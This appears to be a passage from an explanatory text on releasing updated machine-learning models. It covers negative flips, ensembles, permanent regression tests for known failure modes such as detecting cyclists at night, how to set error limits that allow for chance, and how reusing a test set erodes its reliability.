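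Replacing both models with ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks, reduced the rate further, to 1.70%. But the new ensemble had 187 million parameters instead of 12 million, so it would take far more compute to run. These results are from 2020, and researchers are still working on the problem, for example in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025).

A retrained model has to go through the whole acceptance procedure, and so does any patch carried over from the old one.

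### A permanent regression test

In software engineering, a regression test is a check that developers repeat after every change to catch anything that worked before and no longer does. Each confirmed failure mode can become a regression test. The team keeps the written description of the failure, labelled real cases, some nearby cases and a limit on the error rate. None of these cases may enter the training data, so the team has to collect separate examples for repairs. Balayn and colleagues likewise recommend more research on libraries of test cases for image models.

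The limit should allow for chance. Suppose the set contains 200 cyclists at night and the corrected detector's true error rate is 10%. With a limit of 30 errors, an equally good later version would fail the test only about 1% of the time, and a version whose true error rate had risen to 20% would pass about 5% of the time. With a limit of 20 errors, an equally good version would fail more than 40% of the time.

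The team can also directly limit negative flips when it decides whether to release an update. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work that applies such a limit during training, requiring the new model's negative flip rate to be zero or below a set constant. A limit of zero across all cases would block almost every update. It makes more sense for a short list of cases where an error could kill somebody, such as a clearly visible cyclist directly ahead of the car.

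A regression test becomes less reliable as developers repeatedly use it to choose between versions of a model. If they compare 20 versions on the same 200 photographs of cyclists, the winner will score well partly because it happens to suit those photographs. The team should regularly add new cases from deployment and reserve some of them for the final check before a release. It should also keep the tests for failure modes it corrected long ago, since retraining can bring them back.
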